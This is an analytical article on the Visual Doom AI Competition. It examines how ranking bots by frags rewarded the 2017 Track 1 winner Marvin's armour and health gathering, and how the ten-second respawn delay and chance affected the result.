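# Ranking game-playing agents by kills: what a frag count rewards and what it hides

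## Doom deathmatches between programs, and what a frag counts

In the Visual Doom AI Competition, computer programs played the video game Doom against one another. Researchers at Poznan University of Technology in Poland started it in 2016 and it ran again in 2017 and 2018. Doom, which id Software released in 1993, is a first-person shooter, in which the player sees through the eyes of a character who moves through buildings and landscapes shooting enemies. The contest ranked programs solely by frags, the number of opponents a program killed minus the number of times it killed itself. In 2017, the winner of one of the two tracks had middling accuracy but picked up far more armour and health packs than its rivals, which raises the question of what a frag count measures.

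### Deathmatch, armour and rockets

A deathmatch is a timed match in which every player fights every other and returns to play after dying. The article *Deathmatch* in the Doom Wiki, a player-written encyclopedia, credits the modern sense of the word to John Romero, who designed the mode with the programmer John Carmack for up to four people on connected computers. In the contests, programs played instead of people. A program that chooses its own actions in a game is called an agent, and agents entered in Doom contests are also called bots.

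Each player starts with 100 points of health and dies when none are left. Health packs on the map restore 25 points (medikits) or 10 points (stimpacks), but neither raises health above 100. In id Software's original code, which survives in Debian's *p_inter.c*, a player already at 100 can't pick up a medikit. The number of medikits a player collects therefore partly reflects how many injuries the player survived.

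Armour, by contrast, absorbs a share of each hit until its points run out, after which all damage falls on health. Green armour gives 100 armour points and absorbs a third of the damage; blue armour gives 200 points and absorbs half. The Doom Wiki's *Armors* gives the example of a bullet that does 15 points of damage. A player without armour loses 15 health, a player with green armour loses 10 health and 5 armour points, and a player with blue armour loses 8 health and 7 armour points. The contests ran on ZDoom, a modernised game engine that keeps these proportions, according to ZDoom's *Green armor* and *Blue armor*. A player who already has 100 or more armour points cannot pick up green armour.

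Armour therefore makes health packs more useful. Ignoring rounding, a player with full health dies after taking 100 points of damage without armour, 150 in fresh green armour and 200 in fresh blue armour. A medikit restores 25 points of health, enough to offset 25 points of incoming damage without armour, 37.5 with green armour and 50 with blue.

The rocket launcher was the most important weapon in the contests. A rocket flies in a straight line and explodes on the first solid thing it hits. It moves at 700 game units per second, or about 59 km/h on the contest organisers' scale of 128 units to 3 metres, so a distant target has time to step aside. A direct hit does between 20 and 160 points of damage, in steps of 20. The explosion then does additional damage to everyone nearby, equal to 128 points minus their distance in game units. In Gez's example in the ZDoom forum post *Hurting yourself*,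 a player 50 units from the centre takes 78 points. According to Fandom's *Radius attack*, a wall between the player and the explosion blocks this damage entirely, but the explosion can hurt the shooter too. Anyone who fires a rocket at a nearby wall may die from the explosion, and a death from one's own weapon is a suicide.

The table below combines the rocket and armour rules. The figures are calculated from the original game's code, assuming 100 health, a fresh suit of armour and a single rocket.

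| What happens | Damage | Health lost, no armour | Health lost, green armour | Health lost, blue armour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket explodes 50 units away | 78 | 78 | 52 | 39 |
| Rocket explodes right beside the player | 128 | dies | 86 | 64 |
| Weakest possible direct hit, plus explosion | 148 | dies | 100 (dies) | 74 |

A direct hit therefore always kills a player with no armour or with green armour, though only just in the second case. Blue armour saves its wearer from the three weakest of the eight possible strengths of hit. Armour more often helps by protecting against near misses, which are common in narrow corridors. It protects players from their own rockets in the same way.

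### ViZDoom and the competition

The contest runs on ViZDoom, which lets a program play Doom by reading the picture on the screen and pressing the game's buttons. In *ViZDoom*, Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) say they chose Doom because its code is open, it runs on modest machines, and it can draw nearly 7,000 small frames a second on one processor core, compared with the 35 a second at which people play. This speed matters because learning programs need a great deal of practice. The library is still in use, and the Farama Foundation now hosts its documentation.

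Most entrants relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The designer chooses the reward function, the rule for what earns or loses reward.

In Kempka and colleagues' first experiment, the agent stood in a rectangular room opposite one motionless monster. It received 101 points for killing the monster and lost 5 for each missed shot and 1 for each action, so a kill with a single shot on the tenth action scored 91. A designer can also reward things that earn no credit in a contest, such as picking up a medikit. The reward function and the ranking statistic, the single number a contest uses to order its entrants, are separate choices made by different people.

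Poznan University of Technology's *Visual Doom AI Competition (VDAIC) 2016* (2016) objects that computer-controlled opponents in commercial shooters "cheat" by reading the map and everyone's position straight from the game's internal data, whereas a human has only the screen. The contest tested whether a program could play well on a human's information. Teams could train their bots however they liked, but during matches a bot received the screen picture and the figures that a human player also sees, such as remaining health and ammunition. If it requested the depth buffer, an image that records how far away each point in view is, it got random noise. Each bot had a computer to itself, and the game ran at 35 frames a second without pausing for decisions, so a bot that took too long missed frames.

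The 2016 and 2017 competitions had two deathmatch tracks, both with ten-minute matches. Track 1 used a single map that the teams knew in advance, and the only weapon was the rocket launcher each bot started with. *ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018), the organisers' account of the first two editions, describes the map as mostly tight spaces, where a rocket fired into the nearest wall could kill an opponent or, just as easily, the bot that fired it. Track 2 used maps that the teams had not seen, with various weapons to find.

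The published rules for Track 1 mention medikits and ammunition as things to gather. Wydmuch and colleagues add armour to the list.

In every edition, bots had only the information available to a human player, one track was a deathmatch on unknown maps, and frags decided the ranking. AIcrowd wrote in *Visual Doom AI Competition 2018* (2018) that "the best frag collector will emerge victorious". Some other rules changed between editions, including the respawn delay (the time a killed player must wait before returning), which the organisers set at ten seconds in 2017.

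### Frags and the other statistics

*Visual Doom AI Competition (VDAIC) 2017* (Poznan University of Technology, 2017) defines frags as killed opponents minus suicides. A bot that kills 30 opponents in a contest and dies 25 times, 6 of them by its own rockets, would have 30 − 6 = 24 frags. A second bot that kills 24 opponents, never kills itself and is killed 50 times by others would also have 24 frags and tie with the first in the ranking.

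The F/D ratio divides frags by deaths, counting suicides as deaths, and is 0.96 for the first bot and 0.48 for the second. The K/D ratio divides kills by deaths and is 1.2 for the first bot and 0.48 for the second. Video-game players often quote K/D, while the contest's tables use F/D. A bot with many suicides looks much better on K/D than on F/D.

A bot loses no frags directly when an opponent kills it, but it loses one for each suicide, so a rocket that kills both an opponent and the bot that fired it leaves that bot's total unchanged. The total can fall below zero. One bot in 2016 had 149 kills and 727 suicides and ended on −578.

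The formula also counts a kill of the weakest entrant the same as a kill of the strongest. In the original game code, the player whose damage finishes the victim gets the whole frag, so a bot that takes 90 points of health from an opponent gets nothing if another bot fires the last shot. Some frags in a crowded match must therefore go to bots that arrived late to somebody else's fight, though the contest's tables do not show how many.

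For 2017 the organisers extended the game engine to record more than kills and deaths. Wydmuch and colleagues define the additional statistics as follows.

| Statistic | Definition |
|---|---|
| Average speed | Movement speed in km/h, counting 128 game units as 3 metres |
| Attacks | Number of attacks the bot made |
| Shooting precision | Attacks that damaged an enemy, divided by all attacks |
| Detection precision | Attacks made while another player was visible to the bot, divided by all attacks |
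| Hits taken | Number of times an attack hurt the bot |
| Damage taken | Total damage to the bot, in the game's health points |
| Items collected | Ammunition, medikits and armour the bot picked up (in Track 2, also weapons) |

A row of such figures for each agent is a profile, as opposed to a single score. Several of them need careful reading.

In discussions of these contests, "accuracy" means shooting precision, the share of shots that do damage. Damage from a rocket's blast or an exploding barrel counts as well as direct hits, and a rocket that grazes an enemy for 3 points counts as much as one that kills. A bot that does damage with 40 of its 100 shots has a precision of 40%, while one that does damage with 100 of its 400 shots has a precision of 25%, even though it has hurt its opponents more often. Low precision can mean poor aim or a willingness to take shots that are unlikely to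 hit.

Detection precision is closer to a test of perception. Wydmuch and colleagues observe that human players differ in how well they shoot, but their detection precision is close to 100% because they do not fire when they see nobody. The bots, by contrast, often fired at walls.

The definition of damage taken gives the unit but leaves unclear whether damage absorbed by armour counts. If it does not, an armoured bot will show less damage from the same number of rockets, and a reader could mistake its armour for skill at dodging. Hits taken is a useful check, because an armoured bot that dodges badly should show many hits but little damage per hit.

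The published tables omit the damage each bot dealt to others. A later version of ViZDoom added a variable for damage dealt, according to the Farama Foundation's *Enums*, part of the library's documentation. For 2017, a reader has to judge a bot's attack from its kills, its number of shots and the share of shots that did damage.

### What frags stand in for

A proxy is something people measure in place of what they want to know, usually because the latter is hard to measure. An exam mark, for example, is a proxy for knowledge of a subject. Frags were a proxy for skill at deathmatch, which was itself a proxy for what the organisers hoped to evaluate, the state of the art in learning to act from raw images.

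In both 2016 and 2017, the organisers reserved the right to disqualify bots that behaved randomly or were evidently unintelligent, whatever they scored. They presumably thought a bot could collect frags without the intelligence that frags are supposed to indicate.

Wydmuch and colleagues say that the task requires exploring and navigating a three-dimensional space, gathering resources, dodging missiles and bullets, and shooting accurately. Since the organisers asked for gathering as well as aim, if a bot wins because it gathers well, its win doesn't necessarily mean the frag count has failed as a measure.

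There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this. The list was published after the 2017 results were known, and it describes the competition as a whole. According to the same paper's account of the 2016 rules, moving at random and aiming well is enough to be fairly effective in Track 1, while strategic choices, such as where to go and which weapon to use, belong to Track 2. The rocket-only track would therefore be expected to favour agents with better aim. However, entrants knew from the rules from the start that there were medikits to pick up, so those who ignored them could not complain of a hidden criterion.

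The usefulness of a frag count also depends on what the reader wants to learn from it. Apart from luck, it is a good guide to which bot would win another deathmatch on the same map against the same opponents. It is a weaker guide to which bot perceives and aims best, because those are only two of the skills on the organisers' list, and a bot can make up for a weakness in either with enough armour.

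## Match records: the 2017 Doom contest won with armour and health packs

Nine bots played Track 1 in 2017, where the rocket launcher was the only weapon. Eight were that year's entries, and the organisers added F1, the 2016 winner, for comparison. All nine competed in the same ten matches, each lasting ten minutes. Marvin, by Ben Bell, won with 248 frags, and Arnold2, by Guillaume Lample and Devendra Singh Chaplot, came second with 245. Wydmuch (2017) listed prizes of $500 for first place and $300 for second in *CIG 2017 Competition Results*, a message to the entrants.

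Wydmuch and colleagues published these totals for the ten matches:

| Place | Bot | Frags | Kills | Suicides | Deaths | F/D ratio | Attacks | Shooting precision | Detection precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marvin | 248 | 315 | 67 | 213 | 1.16 | 1,654 | 23.5% | 51.6% |
| 2 | Arnold2 | 245 | 314 | 69 | 291 | 0.84 | 1,148 | 32.8% | 64.3% |
| 3 | Axon | 215 | 252 | 37 | 278 | 0.77 | 918 | 27.3% | 47.9% |
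| 4 | TBoy | 198 | 229 | 31 | 330 | 0.60 | 1,901 | 13.9% | 35.4% |
| 5 | F1 | 164 | 179 | 15 | 290 | 0.57 | 587 | 29.5% | 49.8% |
| 6 | YanShi | 158 | 246 | 88 | 273 | 0.58 | 1,404 | 22.6% | 41.3% |
| 7 | DoomNet | 139 | 179 | 40 | 280 | 0.50 | 690 | 29.7% | 63.8% |
| 8 | Turmio | 132 | 209 | 77 | 280 | 0.47 | 928 | 27.8% | 56.5% |
| 9 | AlphaDoom | 109 | 139 | 30 | 281 | 0.39 | 971 | 17.5% | 53.2% |

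The totals are consistent. Every death should be either a kill by another bot or a suicide, and the 2,062 kills and 454 suicides add up to the 2,516 deaths.

Marvin made one more kill than Arnold2 and killed itself two fewer times, which accounts for its three-frag lead. Arnold2 had the best shooting precision in the track and Marvin came sixth, but Marvin fired 44% more rockets, partly because it spent more of each match alive. Multiplying attacks by precision gives about 389 damaging attacks for Marvin and 377 for Arnold2, so Marvin hurt its opponents at least as often as Arnold2 did. Marvin also wasted many rockets, firing nearly half of them when no other player was in view.

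Suicides changed the order further down the table. YanShi made 246 kills, the fourth-highest number, but killed itself 88 times and finished sixth. F1 and DoomNet made 179 kills each, and F1 finished two places higher because it had 15 suicides and DoomNet had 40.

### Items, hits and damage

The table below gives the remaining statistics for each bot. The two per-death columns are calculations from the published totals.

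| Bot | Speed (km/h) | Ammunition | Health packs | Armour | Hits taken | Damage taken | Hits per death | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin | 37.7 | 164 | 354 | 272 | 1,266 | 34,445 | 5.9 | 162 |
| Arnold2 | 40.5 | 239 | 216 | 35 | 674 | 46,681 | 2.3 | 160 |
| Axon | 28.9 | 120 | 125 | 11 | 556 | 42,616 | 2.0 | 153 |
| TBoy | 17.6 | 16 | 39 | 8 | 637 | 51,206 | 1.9 | 155 |
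| F1 | 25.3 | 124 | 113 | 9 | 583 | 46,407 | 2.0 | 160 |
| YanShi | 9.7 | 32 | 41 | 2 | 536 | 41,572 | 2.0 | 152 |
| DoomNet | 42.9 | 873 | 163 | 57 | 642 | 44,820 | 2.3 | 160 |
| Turmio | 23.0 | 142 | 87 | 5 | 577 | 43,066 | 2.1 | 154 |
| AlphaDoom | 25.9 | 126 | 104 | 49 | 672 | 43,118 | 2.4 | 153 |

Marvin picked up 272 of the 448 suits of armour that the nine bots collected. That is more than one per life, while DoomNet, which had the next highest rate, picked up about one every five lives. Marvin also led on health packs, with 354 to Arnold2's 216. This lead is weaker evidence of a difference in behaviour, because a player can pick up a health pack only when hurt, and a bot that lives longer passes more of them. Bots waited ten seconds after each death, so Marvin was alive for about 25% longer than Arnold2 over the ten matches. The extra time might explain a good part of the lead in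 health packs, but it can't explain collecting nearly eight times as much armour.

Wydmuch and colleagues attribute Marvin's win to the medikits and armour it picked up, which "greatly increased his chances of survival". In their account, it did not stand out for accuracy or for avoiding rockets. The hit and death counts fit this explanation well. Marvin took more hits than any other bot but died least, taking about six hits per life compared with about two for the others.

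The hits column is hard to interpret because the nine bots took 6,143 hits in total but made only about 2,400 damaging attacks (attacks times precision, summed over all bots). Some of the excess presumably comes from direct hits, which hurt the victim twice, once by impact and once by blast. A single blast can also hurt several players. The rest must come from bots caught in their own explosions, and Marvin's own rockets may have caused many of the 1,266 hits it took. Its eight opponents made only about 2,000 damaging attacks on all their targets, and 1,601 of their 1,747 kills were of bots other than Marvin, so they are unlikely to account for all of its hits.

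The size of the hits supports the same conclusion. Marvin lost about 27 points per hit, while the other eight bots averaged 74. Green armour would reduce a hit of 74 points to about 49, and even blue armour would reduce it only to 37, so the explosions that hurt Marvin were weaker before its armour absorbed anything. Marvin may have often stood near the edge of its own blasts, in which case its armour was partly protecting it from damage it caused itself, or it may have been good at keeping its distance from other bots' rockets.

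The damage-taken figures add almost nothing to the death counts. Every bot took between 152 and 162 points of damage per death, so the damage column is roughly the deaths column multiplied by 157. Ranking the bots by damage taken gives the same order as ranking them by deaths, except that AlphaDoom and DoomNet swap places.

It is unclear from ViZDoom's documentation whether this column includes damage absorbed by armour. The Farama Foundation defines the variable only as damage taken by the player, and says it was publicly released in version 1.1.5, while the contest ran on version 1.1.2. ViZDoom's *DoomGame* page, which covers a newer version, describes a reward for each point of damage taken but doesn't mention armour there either.

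The damage totals appear to exclude damage absorbed by armour. Each suit of green armour can absorb up to 100 points, and Marvin wore more than one per life. If the engine had counted absorbed damage, Marvin's damage per death should have been far higher than that of bots that hardly ever wore armour, such as Arnold2, but the figures were 162 and 160. This does not prove the point, since Marvin might have died with most of its armour unused or replaced suits that were barely damaged. But excluding absorbed damage would explain why the figure is nearly constant, because any bot must lose its 100 points of health, plus whatever it regained from health packs, before it dies, and the last rocket usually does more damage than necessary.

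### Whether gatherers did better in general

If gathering items wins matches, bots that gathered more should tend to have more frags across the whole field, so one winner with a lot of armour is not enough evidence. A rank correlation measures this tendency by comparing the bots' order by items gathered with their order by frags. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

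The rank correlation for n bots is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each bot's two ranks. Marvin ranked first in frags and sixth in shooting precision, so it adds 5² = 25 to S. For all nine bots, S is 102, so the correlation between frags and precision is 1 − 612/720 = 0.15.

The table gives the same calculation for several statistics, with and without Marvin. Bots with equal totals share the average of their ranks.

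| Statistic | Correlation with frags, all nine bots | Without Marvin |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting precision | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Few deaths | 0.10 | −0.29 |
| Armour collected | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| Health packs collected | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Number of attacks | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Damaging attacks (attacks × precision) | 0.70 | 0.57 |

With nine bots, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Precision, survival and both kinds of pickup fall short. Only the number of damaging attacks reaches that threshold, which is unsurprising because most rockets that did damage in this track killed somebody.

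Most of the evidence that armour helped comes from Marvin. Among the other eight bots, armour had almost no relation to frags, and bots that died more often scored slightly better. TBoy came fourth despite having the worst precision and the most deaths, 330, and collecting only 39 health packs and 8 suits of armour. It fired more rockets than any other bot. YanShi, which moved at less than 10 km/h and picked up two suits of armour in 100 minutes, made more kills than five of the other bots.

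The kind of item a bot gathers also matters. DoomNet, which finished seventh, picked up 1,093 items to Marvin's 790, but 873 of them were ammunition, and it fired only 690 rockets. TBoy fired 1,901 rockets and collected ammunition only 16 times, so running out can't have been much of a danger, and most of DoomNet's collecting was probably wasted effort.

The other eight bots collected too little armour for a fair test of whether it helps. A bot that wears armour in one life out of five has little chance to benefit, and DoomNet and AlphaDoom, the second and third biggest collectors, died about as often as bots with almost no armour. Perhaps armour helps only a bot that wears it most of the time. Marvin is the only such bot in the 2017 records, so the case for hoarding rests on its results alone.

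### A lead of three frags

Marvin's lead over Arnold2 was also too small to show that Marvin was the better scorer. We can roughly estimate the role of luck by treating kills and suicides as independent random events that happen at a steady rate, which makes the variance of each count about equal to the count itself. Since both kills and suicides change the frag total, Marvin's total has a variance of about 315 + 67 = 382 and Arnold2's about 314 + 69 = 383. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is the square root of 765, or about 28 frags.

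Marvin's three-frag lead over Arnold2 is about a tenth of a standard error. For someone with no earlier reason to prefer either bot, the result raises the probability that Marvin would outscore Arnold2 in the long run from 50% to about 54%. Axon, in third place, was 33 frags behind Marvin, or 1.3 standard errors. TBoy was 50 frags behind, which is about the most that chance would easily produce. The contest shows that Marvin was better than F1, which finished 84 frags behind.

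Kills in a deathmatch are not really independent, because each player's chances depend on where the others are. We can check the rough estimate against the 2016 contest, for which ViZDoom published the frags match by match. Arnold, the predecessor of Arnold2, came second with 413 frags, and a bot called Clyde came third with 393. Arnold's lead over Clyde in their ten matches was −1, 4, 4, −1, 15, −10, −3, 9, −8 and 10, so each bot outscored the other in five. The standard deviation is 8 frags per match, or about 25 over ten matches. F1's lead over Arnold in the same contest varied by the same amount. The rules and line-ups were different in 2016, but 25 is close enough to 28 to suggest that the estimate is sound.

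The same figures show a clear lead for F1, which beat Arnold in nine of the ten matches they shared, by an average of 14 frags. Wydmuch and colleagues had no doubt that F1 was the best bot of 2016, but they questioned whether Arnold would have stayed ahead of Clyde if the games had been repeated. Arnold led Clyde by 20 frags, nearly seven times Marvin's lead over Arnold2.

For 2017, their paper gives only totals for Track 1. Frags per match would let researchers measure the variation directly. They could count these from the videos of every round linked in Wydmuch's message, or run new matches with the best 2017 entries, which ViZDoom has released. However, if Marvin's true advantage were 0.3 frags per match, as in the contest, and the standard deviation were 8, they would need about 2,800 matches, or about 470 hours of play, to bring the standard error down to half the advantage.

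Other contests of the time played far more games or were more open about the uncertainty. In the 2017 competition at AIIDE, a conference on AI and digital entertainment, programs played 41,580 games of the strategy game StarCraft. AIIDE put detailed results and replays online. *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, an announcement from a contest between poker programs, included 95% confidence intervals and a warning that the order of first and second place was significant with only slightly more than 65% confidence.

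Marvin and Arnold2 differed clearly in other ways. Marvin died 78 fewer times, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors on the same assumptions, and its shooting precision was 9.3 percentage points lower, a difference of more than five standard errors. Their frag counts were nearly equal, so the records don't show that gathering beat accuracy, only that Marvin matched the most accurate bot in the field on frags while aiming worse and dying much less.

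Item counts for each match would help show whether the armour was responsible. If Marvin scored more in matches where it found more armour, that would be evidence from 10 matches rather than one total, though luck would also play a part. Rerunning the matches without armour on the map would be a better test.

### How Marvin came to gather

Wydmuch and colleagues report that Marvin's makers first trained it on replays of human games, which they had collected themselves. Marvin then practised against Doom's built-in bots, using a reinforcement learning method called A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). In A3C, several copies of an agent play at the same time. One part of the agent chooses actions while another estimates how much reward to expect, and actions that turn out better than expected become more likely.

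Marvin's network had separate outputs for moving and aiming. It could aim up and down, which no bot had managed in 2016. A handwritten aiming routine took over whenever the network's confidence in where to shoot was low, so Marvin's shooting precision reflects both this routine and what the agent learned.

This description doesn't explain why Marvin collected so much armour. Marvin may have copied the habit from the human players in its replays, who presumably picked up armour when they could. But Axon also started from human games, though a small set, and collected only 11 suits. Bell may also have given Marvin a reward for pickups or for staying alive, but the paper doesn't give its reward function. Such rewards were not unusual. The original Arnold's training included one for picking up objects, yet Arnold2, a slightly modified version, found only 35 suits. Marvin might also have run over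 a lot of armour because it moved quickly along certain routes, but DoomNet and Arnold2 moved faster and collected much less.

Designers who read the rules had a reason to value survival, because killed agents had to wait ten seconds to respawn. ViZDoom's *VDAIC 2017 @ CIG* (2017) listed this delay in rules last changed on 21 June, before the 31 July deadline for final entries. Wydmuch and colleagues write that the organisers introduced it partly to discourage "reckless killing". But no available source shows that Bell designed Marvin with the delay in mind. In *2017 agents*, Bozhinovski (2018) asked the competition's mailing list how Marvin and YanShi worked, having found no papers or code. Only Chaplot answered, explaining where to find Arnold's code. Marvin's gathering might therefore have been a strategy for winning under the contest's scoring, or behaviour it learned in training that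 happened to suit the rules.

### Item control as a skill

Many deathmatch players would regard Marvin's hoarding of armour and health as skilled play rather than a trick for scoring well. These items are limited, and a player who takes them becomes harder to kill and keeps them from everybody else until they reappear. Knowing where the items are and getting there before an opponent does is part of playing well.

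Human players practise this. QuakeWorld.nu's *2017 DM Race Contest* invited players of Quake, a later shooter from id Software, to race along set routes between items on deathmatch maps. One route ran from the rocket launcher to the yellow armour, then to a power-up that multiplies damage, a large health pack and finally the red armour. Entrants submitted their times, and anyone who set a world record needed a recording of the run to claim a bonus prize. Players keep world records for such routes because they consider reaching armour quickly an achievement.

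This evidence is indirect, because Quake has different maps, items and movement, and a race doesn't measure how much the armour helps in a match. But it does show that players of a closely related game treated moving between items as a separate skill, worth practising without an opponent.

Wydmuch and colleagues, who organised the Doom contest, counted gathering items among the skills the task required. They judged the 2016 bots decent at aiming and shooting but poor at strategy, in which they included defence, escaping, navigation and exploration. A bot that keeps itself in armour has improved at defence, regardless of how well it aims.

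It is less certain how skilled Marvin was at item control. It had at most 223 lives, counting one for each death and one for the end of each match, so at least 49 of its 272 suits must have replaced armour that it had damaged or used up in the same life. But human item control involves planning, such as leaving a fight to reach the armour first, and the pickup total can't show whether Marvin did this or just ran the same loop over and over. Marvin came only fourth on the unfamiliar maps of Track 2, which had fewer items, although Bell's next bot, Marv2in, won on ten unknown maps in ViZDoom's 2018 results. A more direct test would be to count in the match videos how often Marvin left its path to fetch armour when it had none, and how often it did so when it was already well protected.

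## Theory: how staying alive turns into frags

Neither armour nor staying alive earns frags directly. A bot in armour scores more only if it uses the extra time to make more kills, or if the armour saves it from its own rockets. The 2017 totals are enough to estimate how many frags Marvin gained by living longer, and how much its win depended on the ten-second respawn delay. Goodhart's law and the multitask model of incentives then help explain what the result means for frags as a measure.

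### The factors in a frag count

A bot's kills depend on how long it is alive, how often it attacks, how many of its attacks do damage and how many kills it gets from them. Its frag count is therefore:

frags = live time × attacks per live minute × shooting precision × kills per damaging attack − suicides

Live time is match time minus the time spent waiting to respawn. Multiplying it by attacks per live minute gives the number of attacks, multiplying that by precision gives the number of damaging attacks, and multiplying that by kills per damaging attack gives the number of kills. The equation is true of every bot by definition, so it can't show what caused what, but it can show which factors differed between two bots with equal scores.

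The figures below are calculated from the totals that Wydmuch and colleagues published for Track 1. The ten matches lasted 100 minutes in total, and each death took a bot out of play for 10 seconds. Marvin died 213 times, so it was alive for 64.5 minutes. Arnold2 died 291 times and was alive for 51.5 minutes.

| Factor | Marvin | Arnold2 | Marvin compared with Arnold2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live time (minutes) | 64.5 | 51.5 | +25% |
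| Attacks per live minute | 25.6 | 22.3 | +15% |
| Shooting precision | 23.5% | 32.8% | −28% |
| Kills per damaging attack | 0.81 | 0.83 | −3% |
| Kills | 315 | 314 | about equal |
| Suicides | 67 | 69 | −3% |

Arnold2 killed faster than Marvin, at 6.1 kills per live minute to 4.9. Marvin caught up because it was alive for 13 more minutes in total and fired more often per live minute. This offset its lower precision, so the two bots made almost the same number of damaging attacks. If Marvin had kept its scoring rate but been alive only as long as Arnold2, it would have had about 198 frags, level with TBoy in fourth place.

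The live times are slightly too low, because a bot that died in the last seconds of a match lost less than ten seconds. This error should be less than half a minute per bot. There may also be an error in the other direction. According to the Doom Wiki's *Spawning*, a killed player in the original game returns only after pressing a button, so a bot that was slow to press it would have lost more than ten seconds.

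### Which factors depend on aim

Of these factors, shooting precision depends most on aim, but it also depends on when a bot chooses to fire. Dividing shooting precision by detection precision roughly estimates how often a bot did damage when it fired with another player in view. The estimate assumes that rockets fired with nobody in view did no damage, which is not quite right because a blast can hit a player just out of sight.

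| Bot | Live minutes | Attacks per live minute | Estimated precision with a player in view | Kills per damaging attack | Frags per live minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin | 64.5 | 25.6 | 46% | 0.81 | 3.84 |
| Arnold2 | 51.5 | 22.3 | 51% | 0.83 | 4.76 |
| Axon | 53.7 | 17.1 | 57% | 1.01 | 4.01 |
| TBoy | 45.0 | 42.2 | 39% | 0.87 | 4.40 |
| F1 | 51.7 | 11.4 | 59% | 1.03 | 3.17 |
| YanShi | 54.5 | 25.8 | 55% | 0.78 | 2.90 |
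| DoomNet | 53.3 | 12.9 | 47% | 0.87 | 2.61 |
| Turmio | 53.3 | 17.4 | 49% | 0.81 | 2.48 |
| AlphaDoom | 53.2 | 18.3 | 33% | 0.82 | 2.05 |

By this estimate, about two-thirds of the precision gap between Marvin and Arnold2 came from Marvin firing more often when nobody was in view, and the rest came from Marvin's worse aim. Arnold2 had the best overall shooting precision in the track, but F1, Axon and YanShi were more precise when somebody was in view.

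Kills per damaging attack depend partly on aim, because a direct hit does more damage than a near miss. They also depend on the victim's health and armour, and on whether another bot has already hurt the victim. F1 and Axon had more kills than damaging attacks, so some of their rockets must have killed two opponents at once. *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning* (Wu and Tian, 2017) reports that F1 often used explosions against a moving enemy by shooting the wall instead of the enemy.

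Attacks per live minute varied most, with TBoy firing nearly four times as often as F1. Bots that fired more often tended to have lower precision (the rank correlation is −0.63), presumably because they took more bad shots. Bad shots do a bot little harm unless it kills itself. TBoy killed itself once for every 61 rockets it fired, compared with once in 25 for Marvin and once in 17 for Arnold2, so it could fire often with less risk.

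Live time depends on armour, health packs and dodging, but also on aim, since a dead opponent can't shoot back. Aim and survival therefore can't be completely separated. Some of Arnold2's 51.5 live minutes were a result of its aim.

### What a death costs

Arnold2 scored 4.76 frags per live minute, so it lost about 0.8 frags on average to the ten-second wait after each death. It lost about 1.8 to each suicide, because the formula also subtracts a frag.

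If Arnold2 had died only as often as Marvin, it would have had 78 fewer deaths and 13 more live minutes. At its usual rate, it would have gained about 62 frags in that time. To gain as many by shooting better, it would have needed to raise its precision from 32.8% to about 39%. These figures assume that its suicides would have grown in proportion to its live time. If they had stayed at 69, it would have gained about 79 frags, equivalent to raising its precision to about 41%.

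Survival also improves a bot's rank by keeping frags from its rivals. Opponents killed Marvin 146 times, compared with an average of 240 times for the other eight bots, not counting suicides. Had they killed Marvin 240 times too, they would have shared about 94 more frags, or 12 each, and Arnold2 would probably have won. Some of those kills might have replaced kills of other bots, so 12 is probably too high, but Marvin won by only three frags. Surviving has this benefit even when killed players return immediately.

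### Changing the respawn delay

The effect of the delay is easier to see if we think of a match as a series of lives. Suppose a bot lives for an average of ℓ seconds, scores q frags per life and then waits d seconds to return. Each life and the wait after it take ℓ + d seconds, so over T seconds of play the bot scores:

frags = T × q / (ℓ + d)

Here q is the F/D ratio. Marvin scored 1.16 frags per death and lived for 18.2 seconds on average, while Arnold2 scored 0.84 and lived for 10.6 seconds. With T = 6,000 and d = 10, the formula gives their actual totals of 248 and 245. Changing d while keeping q and ℓ the same roughly estimates how they would have done under other rules.

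| Respawn delay | Marvin's frags | Arnold2's frags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 384 | 476 |
| 5 seconds | 302 | 323 |
| 10 seconds (actual) | 248 | 245 |
| 20 seconds | 183 | 165 |

With no delay, Arnold2 wins easily and Marvin falls to fourth, behind TBoy on 440 and Axon on 401. Marvin and Arnold2 tie at a delay of about nine seconds, so Marvin's win depended on the organisers choosing a delay at least that long.

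With no respawn delay, ranking bots by total frags is the same as ranking them by frags per live minute. As the delay gets longer, the ranking moves towards the order of their F/D ratios, because bots spend most of the match waiting and each bot's total depends mainly on how many frags it gets per life. The delay the organisers chose therefore also determined how much survival counted.

The same calculation can add a delay to the 2016 contest, which had none. Wu and Tian's match-by-match table shows that F1 and Arnold each played 11 of the 12 matches, or 6,600 seconds. F1 won with 559 frags and 413 deaths, while Arnold had 413 frags and 217 deaths. At the same rates, a ten-second delay would have left F1 with about 344 frags and Arnold with about 311, cutting F1's lead from 146 to about 33. Chance produces differences of about 25 frags between these bots over ten matches, so F1's win would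 no longer have been clear. A delay of more than about 20 seconds would have put Arnold ahead.

The delay would instead have widened the gap between Arnold and third-placed Clyde. In 2016 Clyde died 509 times but finished only 20 frags behind Arnold. It would have finished about 89 behind with the delay.

### Why these estimates are rough

The main problem is that a different delay would change every bot's behaviour and surroundings at once. In 2017 the nine bots spent so much time waiting that on average only 4.8 were alive. With no delay, each bot would have faced eight live opponents instead of about four, giving it more targets but also more rockets to avoid. If this had raised every bot's kill and death rates in the same proportion, Arnold2 would still have beaten Marvin. But the change might have put bots that rely on armour at a disadvantage.

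Items are limited, too. *Spawning* explains that in one of Doom's deathmatch modes, items return a while after a player takes them, and a player can wait on the spot to get them first. Marvin picked up 4.2 suits of armour per live minute while about half its rivals were out of the game. It would have struggled to keep this up if all of them had been competing for the same suits. Arnold2 couldn't simply have copied Marvin's survival either, because it would have needed much of the armour that Marvin picked up.

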